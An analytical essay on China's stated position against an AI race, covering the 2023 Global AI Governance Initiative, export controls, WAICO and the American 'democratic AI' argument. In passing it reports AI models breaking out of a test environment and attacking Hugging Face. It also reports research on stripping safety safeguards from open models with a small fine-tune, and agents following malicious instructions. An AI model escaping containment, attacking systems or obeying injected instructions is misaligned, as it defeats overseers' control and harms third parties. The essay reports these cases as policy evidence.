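# China's official position on the AI race and on who should build AGI

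## Who speaks for China on AI, and what the 2023 Initiative says

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether it matters which country first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Since 2023 the Chinese government has held that states should not race each other to develop AI or develop it inside closed groups of allies, and that every country has an equal right to develop it, whatever its political system.

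Chinese officials make this argument about AI in general and seldom mention AGI by name. The Chinese phrase for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also a loose label for general-purpose AI, so a document that contains it may not be about human-level machines. In an AI race, countries or companies compete to develop the most capable AI first. Export controls are government limits on selling or transferring technology abroad. Those discussed here are mostly American and restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

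The founding text of China's position is the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative"), a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023.

### Official and unofficial voices

A remark by a Chinese scientist or newspaper is not a statement by the Chinese government, and official statements also differ in authority. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, ranks Chinese statements by authority to help analysts interpret Beijing's warnings before a military conflict. Because the ranking is based on party and state office, it applies reasonably well to statements about AI, though it was not designed for them.

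Xi, the Communist Party's general secretary and China's president, ranks highest, followed by the premier and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the remaining vice premiers and Politburo members, ministers, and provincial leaders. Xi announced the Initiative himself. Premier Li Qiang unveiled a follow-up action plan in 2025 and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*. Beijing sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as Xi's special representative, Geopolitechs reported in *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*. It had sent only a vice minister to the British summit in 2023. However, rank is an imperfect measure of interest. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that Chinese leaders believed the British had invited them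 at the last minute, whereas the French invited them early and at leader level.

Few of Xi's own words on AI are public. Before he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his fullest remarks came from Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of those. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed this out in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech. The best evidence of the official line is therefore the texts he has publicly put his name to.

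Below the leaders, institutions speak with different kinds of authority. A formal statement by the foreign ministry outranks one by its spokesperson, which outranks an answer at a routine press briefing. The ministry leads AI diplomacy and now has a Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo. In July 2026, Sun still described Chinese policy as carrying out the Initiative (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Godwin and Miller's table does not rank ambassadors. China's mission to the United Nations delivers the government's position there, and it is safest to treat its speeches as official but less authoritative than a minister's. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI inside the country. Sheehan describes it as a party-centred body focused mainly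 on domestic matters, so its regulations are better evidence of what Chinese companies must do than of what Beijing wants from other states.

Scientists, think tanks, companies and most commentators in state media do not speak for the government. Godwin and Miller count only one newspaper, *People's Daily*, as a channel for authoritative comment on international disputes, chiefly through its editorials and "commentator articles". They count commentary from the Xinhua news agency only when Xinhua marks it as authorised. In its coverage of the Initiative, the state-run Global Times cited experts who said that Western rule-making on AI mostly protects Western interests, a charge that does not appear in the official text.

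Still, some Chinese experts who write about AI risk also advise the government. In autumn 2023 the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened a meeting with Western colleagues. The group's joint statement warned that AI may pose an existential risk within decades. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise working on AI safety, reported the statement and an article on similar risks. Two of the article's Chinese co-authors, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, sat on an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. According to Sheehan, principles drafted by the ministry's expert committees have influenced the wording of the Initiative. An expert's view can therefore indicate what advice officials receive, but it becomes Chinese policy only when an official text adopts it.

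### October 2023

Xi announced the Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, held in the tenth year of China's overseas infrastructure programme. His keynote, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), included two sentences on AI, under the fifth of eight promised steps. He also rejected "bloc politics" and "unilateral sanctions", but he was talking about the Belt and Road, not AI.

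The day before, on 17 October, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes a new test of "performance density", meant to stop chip designers from slipping just under the old limit, and a licence requirement that follows any company with its headquarters in China wherever in the world it buys. The department gave military uses of AI as its main reason and also named surveillance and human rights abuses. (The 2023 rules are no longer the whole picture: later changes allowed sales to China of some advanced chips, among them Nvidia's H200, as Digital Watch noted in *TikTok restructures operations for US market*.)

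The grievance behind the Initiative predates the rules of 17 October. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, traced it to a November 2022 position paper in which China denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology, a month after the first American chip controls. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, complained to the Security Council that an unnamed developed country was building "exclusive small clubs". The Initiative restated these complaints as a general principle.

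Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, two weeks after Xi's speech. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, cited the Initiative there, and China signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States.

### The clauses

The Initiative consists of a short preamble and what Trivium China's *Can't every AI superpower just get along?* (2023) called "eleven high-level principles". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the English text as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), differs from the English in several important places.

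The Initiative says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". This clause is the most relevant to who should build AGI, because it means a country's form of government shouldn't affect its right to develop AI. Under it, other states would have to stop treating one-party rule as a reason to keep China from advanced AI, and China would have to concede the same right to every other country. The clause sets no limit on capability, so read literally it would cover AGI, but that is an inference. It also allows competition, since a state could use its equal right to try to get ahead of all the others. The word "race" does not appear in the Initiative.

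China opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups "to obstruct other countries from developing AI". This demand applies mainly to the United States and the allies that coordinate technology policy with it. The Chinese version specifies *malicious* obstruction (恶意阻挠), a qualifier missing from the English. Neither version opposes groups as such, which leaves room for Chinese-backed ones like the AI study group that Xi had proposed in August 2023 for BRICS, the club of large emerging economies. China does give up the option of building a closed group of its own. That was a small concession in 2023, when, as Huang observed, China was behind on the most advanced systems and had more to lose from being excluded than to gain from excluding others.

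**Monopolies and coercive measures.** The Initiative opposes using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers and disrupt the AI supply chain. Export controls are the obvious target, though the text names neither them nor the United States. Here too, the Chinese version refers to *maliciously* cutting the supply chain. American officials would answer that they are protecting national security, not acting out of malice, and the Initiative offers no test for deciding which description is right. Applied evenly, the clause would also cover China if it withheld materials or components that other countries' AI industries need.

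The 2023 Initiative says developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and make their systems easier to explain and predict. This applies to research and development organisations everywhere, including those in China. Governments have a role in an adjacent proposal, which calls for testing based on levels of risk. The Initiative doesn't specify a threshold at which a developer must stop, and "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy.

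**Sovereignty and non-interference.** AI suppliers must respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and obey local law. The Chinese version also requires them to accept those countries' jurisdiction. For a foreign company in China, local law includes the 2023 generative AI rules, which require it to uphold "Core Socialist Values". For China, the duty to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws is among the most concrete in the text, because Chinese companies export AI widely. The Initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or meddle in another country's social system. The Chinese wording is narrower and opposes using an *advantage* in AI technology for these ends, which reflects a worry about whoever is ahead. Basu sees a difficulty in China meeting its own obligations, because a Chinese language model might censor material on, say, the right to protest wherever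 in the world a customer runs it.

China calls for countries to share AI knowledge and release technology "under open-source terms", though the Chinese text uses the milder verb "encourage" (鼓励). This applies as much to American companies that keep their best models closed as to Chinese ones. It makes no exception for dangerous systems, which is hard to reconcile with another clause on keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists. Concordia AI reported that, in the same weeks, a team from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara found that 100 harmful training examples and one hour on a single graphics processor could remove the safeguards from openly released models while leaving them largely useful.

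In the 2023 Initiative, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on creating an international body to govern AI. Other states would have to move rule-making from groups such as the G7, where China has no seat, to a forum where developing countries are the majority. China commits only to supporting discussions and leaves the powers of any resulting body open. Under the Initiative, decisions would also be made by consensus, with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", so any single government, including China's, could block a measure it disliked.

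The 2023 Initiative does not mention AGI. The term was already familiar in China, where Guangdong province issued a policy on AGI innovation within a month, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*. Xi's Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), does not mention AGI either, although he warned in it of losing control of AI.

The Initiative is also not binding. It opens its list of principles with "we would like to suggest", and it has no signatories, deadlines or means of verification. Zhang (2023) sent it to the UN Secretary-General "for your reference" in his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document. Circulation required no vote and did not imply that other states endorsed it.

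The Initiative also lists "peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom" as the common values of humanity and asks that AI development conform to them. In its dispute with Washington, Beijing therefore accepts democracy as a standard for AI, but it leaves the word undefined and denies that democracy belongs to one group of countries.

### First readings

The foreign ministry's summary of the Initiative gives some idea of its priorities. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued on the day of Xi's speech, includes the objection to ideological lines and exclusive groups among the "core components", along with risk testing, the UN and help for developing countries. It omits the clauses on open source, sovereignty and technological monopolies.

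Concordia AI judged the Initiative the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on international AI governance, and saw Xi's personal announcement as a sign of its importance. Naoko Eto, a political scientist writing in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, found it short and lacking in depth. But Eto's account also suggests that Xi's backing matters, since a data security initiative that the foreign minister launched in 2020 soon faded from view.

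Analysts largely agreed about China's motives. Huang saw that the language on testing and risk mirrored British and American proposals, while other language defended China's sovereignty and access to AI, and thought the shared security concerns left room for cooperation. The editors of ChinaTalk, which published Huang's essay, added that the call for open source was awkward so soon after the Chinese regulator had blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* expected the offer of help to poorer countries to strengthen Beijing's leadership among them. Eto went further and suggested that Xi's government probably regards writing AI rules as a competition in itself. Basu, writing after more than two further years of diplomacy, reads the sovereignty and UN language as a way to spread state control over technology.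 These are inferences about China's purpose, and its argument for equal access can be sound even if it is self-interested.

Gao Lin, a bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration, linked access and safety more bluntly in person at a briefing on the Initiative for Chinese and foreign reporters on 24 November 2023. *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, published by Geopolitechs, translates Gao's central question as "if we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?"

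## China's case against an AI race and against rival blocs

Chinese officials have made their case against an AI race piece by piece, in speeches over three years. They argue that countries competing without agreed rules will neglect safety, and that a failure in one country can harm the rest. They also argue that closed groups of advanced countries keep the benefits of AI from poorer ones. All states, they say, should therefore write the rules together through the United Nations.

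### The case in officials' own words

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, gave the clearest warning about competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He said that if countries fell into "disorderly competition", AI governance would become a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people fail to act on. He also promised that China would not "engage in excessive international competition", according to *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai.

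Ding did not explain how competition makes AI less safe. The usual explanation is that a developer who expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut testing short, even if both would prefer to take longer. South Korea, a US ally, has voiced a similar worry. Its president, Lee Jae-myung, told the Security Council in September 2025 that an AI arms race could deepen instability, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

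China's claim that AI's risks cross borders is the hardest to dispute. Ambassador Zhang told the Security Council on 18 July 2023 that terrorist misuse of AI would threaten international peace, and he wanted people to keep the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments" (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). On 5 June 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning described AI as a challenge for humanity to face together and said it should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, 2026, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*). Sun gave a more specific example in August 2026, mentioning reports of AI models that can attack critical infrastructure (Sun, 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*).

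Along with his complaint about closed groups, Zhang demanded that developing countries get equal access to AI products and services. Ding spoke of preventing "a game reserved for rich countries and rich people". The most authoritative statement came from Xi, who called in his Shanghai speech of 17 July for countries to develop AI as "a symphony of international cooperation", not as a "solo performance" by any one of them. He also warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, the official transcript).

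Zhang and Ding both wanted the UN to have the central role. Premier Li Qiang developed the general position into a programme at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He presented AI as a public good and made three broad proposals, on wider access, joint innovation and joint governance (Geopolitechs, 2025). China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Yao (2026), in the Fudan University study *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, describes the work under the plan as open-source models, training, digital infrastructure, industrial projects and closer ties to multilateral bodies. Most of this work is about spreading AI, with little on restraining the leading countries.

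Chinese officials argue for one universal forum because they worry that a race will produce dangerous systems and that poorer countries will miss the benefits. The second worry is a good reason to include nearly every state, but the first supports their argument less well. The states that most need to agree on safety are the few that can build dangerous systems, so a small forum could address that worry just as well, and probably faster.

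Ding cited nuclear safety and biosecurity as precedents for UN leadership, but they give his case limited support. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for inspections, but it recognises only five states, including China, as nuclear-weapon states. The Biological Weapons Convention gives all its members the same obligations but has no inspectors. Neither treaty combines equal rights with effective checks, as an AGI treaty based on China's principles would have to.

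### Summits and the General Assembly

China's record at AI summits mostly fits its preference for wide membership. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul. In Paris in February 2025, it signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. China and the United States endorsed the declaration that followed the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

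Yao complains that Western governments have played down safety, and cites the meetings in Paris and New Delhi, where the agenda moved towards innovation and investment. That is a fair description of both meetings, but China endorsed their outcomes, and an agenda built around development suits it well.

China's main success at the UN is a July 2024 General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. China sponsored it, the United States supported it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus. Its adoption shows that China's case for wider access to AI can win nearly universal support. However, the resolution is not binding and did not require any country to slow its AI development or share its most advanced systems.

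### A race of a different kind

China opposes an AI race but accepts competition. Xie Feng, its ambassador to the United States, said in May 2026 that it was "only natural" for the two leading AI countries to compete. CGTN (2026) reported that he wanted them to run a race to the top and check their brakes before setting off. In *People's Daily* on 23 September, he said they should compete to drive innovation, keep AI safe and controllable, encourage civilisations to learn from each other, and improve global governance.

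A week later, Xie drew the distinction most sharply in an interview that Newsweek published on 30 September. He said relations between the two countries should be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle". He was describing the relationship as a whole, but he then called for "guardrails and brakes" on AI instead of an arms race, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026).

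Xie's contrast between wrestling and running captures China's objection to export controls quite well, because a wrestler wins by holding the other person down, while a runner can win just by running faster. It addresses Ding's worry about safety much less well. Runners who keep catching up with each other are under constant pressure to go faster, and that pressure tempts developers to skip tests. Beijing could get everything Xie asked for and still be in the kind of competition Ding warned about.

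The speeches also do not propose slowing down. Ding compared safety rules to the brakes on a car, which let the driver step on the accelerator with confidence. Xi called AI a "rare, historic opportunity" and wanted it to gallop "with both speed and stability". Zhang came closest to asking for restraint. In 2023 he said leading companies should avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences, but he did not say which technologies or who would decide.

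Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in September 2026 that China, having missed the industrial revolution and then suffered a century of humiliation, wants access to technology and "to get ahead as quickly as I can". *What the West misses when it judges China's dogged AI pursuit* (2026) reported the conversation. Balakrishnan admitted in it that he was imagining China's point of view, but his account matches what Chinese leaders say about opportunity.

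Many Americans assume that China would not slow down even if the United States did so first. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, calls that assumption "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Nobody has tested it, but none of these officials promised that China would match an American slowdown, even though such a promise would be easy to make.

### Do chip controls feed the race?

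On export controls, China turns its case against racing into a practical demand. In Shanghai, Xi asked other states to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, by which China means restricting trade and technology on security grounds that do not justify the restrictions. Xie told Newsweek that "technological decoupling, enclosure, and self-isolation are the real recipe for risk". He cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped them using a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The incident shows that open models can help defenders, but it does not rule out that they can also help attackers.

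An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) gives some support to the idea that the controls intensify the race. It said that American-led restrictions had spurred China to develop its own technology and sharpened the rivalry. Many in China also see the pressure as permanent. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong, opens with a history of steadily growing pressure, from the blacklisting of Huawei in Trump's first term to Biden's "small yard, high fence" policy. It also reports that the second Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models. A Chinese planner who accepts that history has little reason to think the United States would reward restraint.

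The writer Sebastian Mallaby reached a similar conclusion from the American side after visiting China. According to The Wire China, he argued that the chip controls have failed and that Washington should seek a safety agreement with Beijing, as it did with Moscow on nuclear weapons. That would be a deal between two powers, not the universal rule-making that China asks for.

However, China's ambition predates the controls. Zhang told the Security Council that "technology leadership" was a basic principle of China's 2017 AI plan, and the first American chip controls came five years after the plan. If Balakrishnan is right about the industrial revolution, the motive is much older. Lifting the controls would not remove that ambition, and it would give Chinese developers more computing power to pursue it.

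The best argument for keeping export controls on chips is that they weaken a rival, and a country with a comfortable lead can take its time over safety. But this works only if the leader uses its lead that way. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, has described concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. An administration that holds this view may use the extra time to get further ahead.

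A stronger China might also be more careful. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, recalled that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged. As the models approached the frontier, Beijing began to give safety more attention. Lu left open whether this change came from conviction or opportunism. It happened while the controls were in force, so it is a weak argument for removing them.

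Ending the controls and changing nothing else would probably add a stronger competitor to the race. Ending them could reduce racing as part of a deal in which both countries limited their most capable systems and could verify each other's compliance. Neither Xi in Shanghai nor Xie in his interviews offered such a deal. In September 2025, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that states that do not trust each other need agreements they can verify, and that researchers were still developing the software and hardware to do so.

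### The American refusal

The United States objects to UN rule-making on AI in general, not just to China's proposals. At the Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the refusal in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, saying AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

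CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives two reasons besides dislike of bureaucracy. The administration wants American AI to become the world's benchmark, and it doubts that AI poses a danger large enough to justify global rules.

Kratsios rejected something much stronger than anything the UN has built. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel has 40 experts who assess evidence, and the first full dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, according to Yao. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or stop a company from training a model. The American objection makes more sense as an attempt to keep these bodies from becoming a regulator.

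China has responded by restating its position. Sun described the UN as "the main channel for global AI governance" in a speech in Xi'an on 21 August 2026, with the UN's deputy secretary-general in the audience. He warned against a "law of the jungle" in which a few countries or companies monopolise AI resources. He did not mention Kratsios or explain how a UN process would avoid the slowness that Americans complain about.

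That omission matters because Xi wants a "consensus-based" framework "at an early date". An early agreement that carries any real powers is very unlikely if consensus includes the United States, and if it doesn't, the rules would leave out one of the two countries they most need to cover. Washington has agreed to talk to Beijing directly about AI, so it objects more to UN control than to negotiation.

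### WAICO

China has also created its own organisation alongside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li proposed it in his 2025 speech, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. More countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), the Fudan centre where Yao works.

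SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 members of WAICO as of August 2026 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Sixteen are in Asia (including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Malaysia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The United States, Japan, India, Thailand and all European Union countries are not members, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening of WAIC, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

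Under the agreement, a council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. SESEC lists three priorities: training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. WAICO is still at an early stage. In November 2026, when WAICO had 38 founding members, China became the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

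WAICO is not an exclusive group by China's own definition. In the Initiative, China objects to groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and any state can join WAICO. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said on 17 June 2026 that all parties were welcome (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

But a group open to everyone can still serve one country's side in a rivalry. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum, called WAICO "a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies" and a way of moving developing countries onto Chinese AI systems. She thought its offer was more attractive than those of China's earlier attempts at such organisations, because many governments cannot afford the best American models and resent following rules they did not write. She wanted to see a broader range of members before concluding that it had real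 support. SESEC is also undecided about whether the open structure will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards.

Chinese scholars answer that the purpose is to help countries build their own abilities. Yao presents WAICO as a platform for the Global South, rejects "a closed rule system defined by a small number of countries", and says cooperation should not create "new forms of technological dependency". Chen Zhimin, a vice president of Fudan, said in CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026) that WAICO would raise the general level of AI governance. Chen's hope about results does not address Schaefer's point about whose technology the members will end up using.

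Malaysia, a founding member, illustrates the disagreement. Yao offers it as an example of sovereign AI. A Malaysian company runs Chinese AI chips and open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a national laboratory has adapted models from another Chinese firm, Z.ai. Malaysia can keep running a model it has downloaded even if relations with Beijing sour, but it would still need a supplier for the next generation of chips. The United States makes partners a very similar offer, with Kratsios promising to help them build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure.

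Xi's pledges to developing countries in July 2026 also covered only limited kinds of help. Over five years China will provide 5,000 training places, open AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. These could be quite useful, but none would bring a poorer country much closer to building AGI. Despite the equal right to develop AI, most of WAICO's members will in practice still depend on what China or the United States has built.

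## Should democracies build AGI first? The American argument and China's answer

If most countries will depend on AI from China or the United States, they have good reason to care which one builds AGI first. Many American executives, officials and analysts think it should be the United States, alone or with allies. Their argument, often called "democratic AI", is that AI built by democracies and reflecting their values should stay ahead of AI built under authoritarian rule.

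### The argument at its strongest

A government with AGI could run many copies of it to work on weapons, cyberattacks and better AI. If this sped up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up. Nobody knows whether this would happen, but who builds AGI first matters even if the chance is modest.

Democracies have better ways of checking power. Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it and journalists can expose it, while the Chinese Communist Party faces no election it could lose. Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. AGI could remove that check by replacing them with machines trained to obey, so a one-party state with AGI might become impossible to dislodge. The argument assumes only that mistakes are easier to correct in democracies, not that democracies are virtuous.

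Supporters of the American argument conclude that democracies should lead, and most add that democracies should deny rivals the means to catch up, above all advanced chips. Someone could agree that democracies should lead but oppose denying rivals those means, for instance because chip controls may intensify the race.

The argument assumes that whoever builds AGI can control it. If nobody can, a system that escapes a laboratory in California is as dangerous as one that escapes a laboratory in Beijing.

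### From democracies to American leadership

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the case in a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024. He said the only options were a future in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. He also wanted a continuing dialogue with China.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned the argument into a strategy he called an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find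 it better to stop competing and accept the offer.

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the United States led in AI and would stay ahead. He warned other governments that partnering with an authoritarian regime would give that regime a hold over their information infrastructure. He gave little weight to the danger that nobody would control AI, and said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

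The present administration's version of the argument has less to do with democracy and involves three aims that a dictatorship could also have. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that winning the AI race requires the best technology, secure supply chains, and American-led systems as "the global default".

The political argument is more prominent outside government. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, argues that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds and uses it. It says the Communist Party tolerates no independent centres of power and treats AI as a tool of statecraft. The party could use Chinese models for censorship, espionage or war, or gain leverage as other countries come to depend on them.

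Some of the evidence in the CNAS study fits this argument poorly. The study cites a 2025 American government evaluation, which found that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That is a serious security flaw, but a careless company could produce it under any government. CNAS accepts that some of the risks come from any capable system that lacks adequate safeguards.

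CNAS also criticises the idea of an "AI race". It argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyberattack by itself is a threat whether or not an American system is better. CNAS makes this case in its study's summary without mentioning AGI, but if it is right, reaching AGI first would not make the United States safe from a China that reached it a year later. Most of the study's recommendations are accordingly about living with Chinese AI. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to assess each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of release, and the State Department to meet a core group of allies every month.

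### The San Francisco declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists the others as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They signed it at a retreat that Helberg convened for Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. The initiative had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by its second summit in June, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

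The State Department presents the declaration as protection for the supply chains of "Super Intelligence". The Trump administration now uses that term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explained in *What's In A Name?*, so the wording does not mean that the ten countries agreed to build AGI together.

The signatories agree that economic security is fundamental to national security, and agree to diversify their suppliers and work together against economic coercion and disruption. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (Guancha.cn (观察者网), 2026) reports that the text's "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how, along with the parts and methods needed to make them, and that its "critical infrastructure" ranges from ports and power systems to digital platforms. Five working groups will deal with innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure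 industrial hubs, and technology security.

The declaration does not name China, but its language on non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfers makes the target fairly clear, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) noted. The declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies or binding joint export controls. Guancha.cn, citing the Financial Times, said some EU governments worried that Washington's rules were too broad and could limit their freedom to regulate.

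The membership complicates both sides' arguments. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies whose people do not elect their governments, so this is not the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed. But their inclusion also makes it hard to accuse Washington of dividing the world by ideology, because the division it has drawn is between its partners and China.

### Beijing's reply

A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 16 November whether the declaration would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that China has always regarded AI as the common wealth of all humanity. She said countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子), and should work together so that AI serves everyone. The state broadcaster CCTV carried the answer. On the summit, Mao said only that the two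 governments were in contact.

Mao largely repeated the Initiative, but she objected to closed groups in general, not just to those that obstruct other countries. Under the Initiative's narrower wording, Beijing would have to show that the ten countries were holding China back, which is difficult while the declaration has no controls of its own. The State Department denies any such purpose. It said when it launched Pax Silica that the effort was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY.

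*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an unofficial commentary by the state-run Science and Technology Daily, was much blunter. The newspaper accused the United States of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and predicted that excluding China would raise costs and drive customers away from American companies.

Statements by Chinese officials contain most of an answer to the argument that democracies should build AGI first. The officials have not answered it point by point, however, and the reader has to infer some of the connections.

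Officials openly state the first part, that a country's political system gives it no special right to build advanced AI. This claim follows from the "social system" clause of the Initiative.

Chinese officials also say that AI must stay under human control and benefit everyone. On 4 November, for example, Mao called for AI to remain "safe, reliable and controllable", according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). Officials list control and benefit as duties for every developer, not as a way to choose between countries. The idea that these duties should replace the political system as the test of who may build AGI is therefore an inference.

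Chinese officials come close to saying that talk of democracy is a cover for containing China. At the same briefing, Mao was asked about a British warning that China would very probably use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. She accused Britain of pouring the "new wine" of suppressing China's AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks. She was responding to a security claim, so extending her accusation to the word "democratic" is an inference, though it fits Beijing's complaint about ideological lines.

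Helberg's aims and the choice of partners give some support to the charge of containment. But even if Washington is using democracy as a cover for containment, one-party rule with AGI could still be as dangerous as Altman and Amodei fear.

No Chinese official appears to have said publicly which country should reach AGI first. The Initiative and Xi's 2026 speech do not mention AGI, and Mao was talking about AI in general. If the Initiative's principles extend to AGI, any country may build it and the order does not matter. That answer would not satisfy someone who expects the first country to build AGI to gain decisive power, because an equal right to build it would then do little for the other countries.

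### Whose control?

"Controllable" (可控) has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy, but its meaning varies. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, says it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official who asks for controllable AI may therefore want a chatbot that keeps to the party line, a system hackers can't take over, or a chip Washington can't cut off, none of which is the same as an AI that people can reliably correct or stop.

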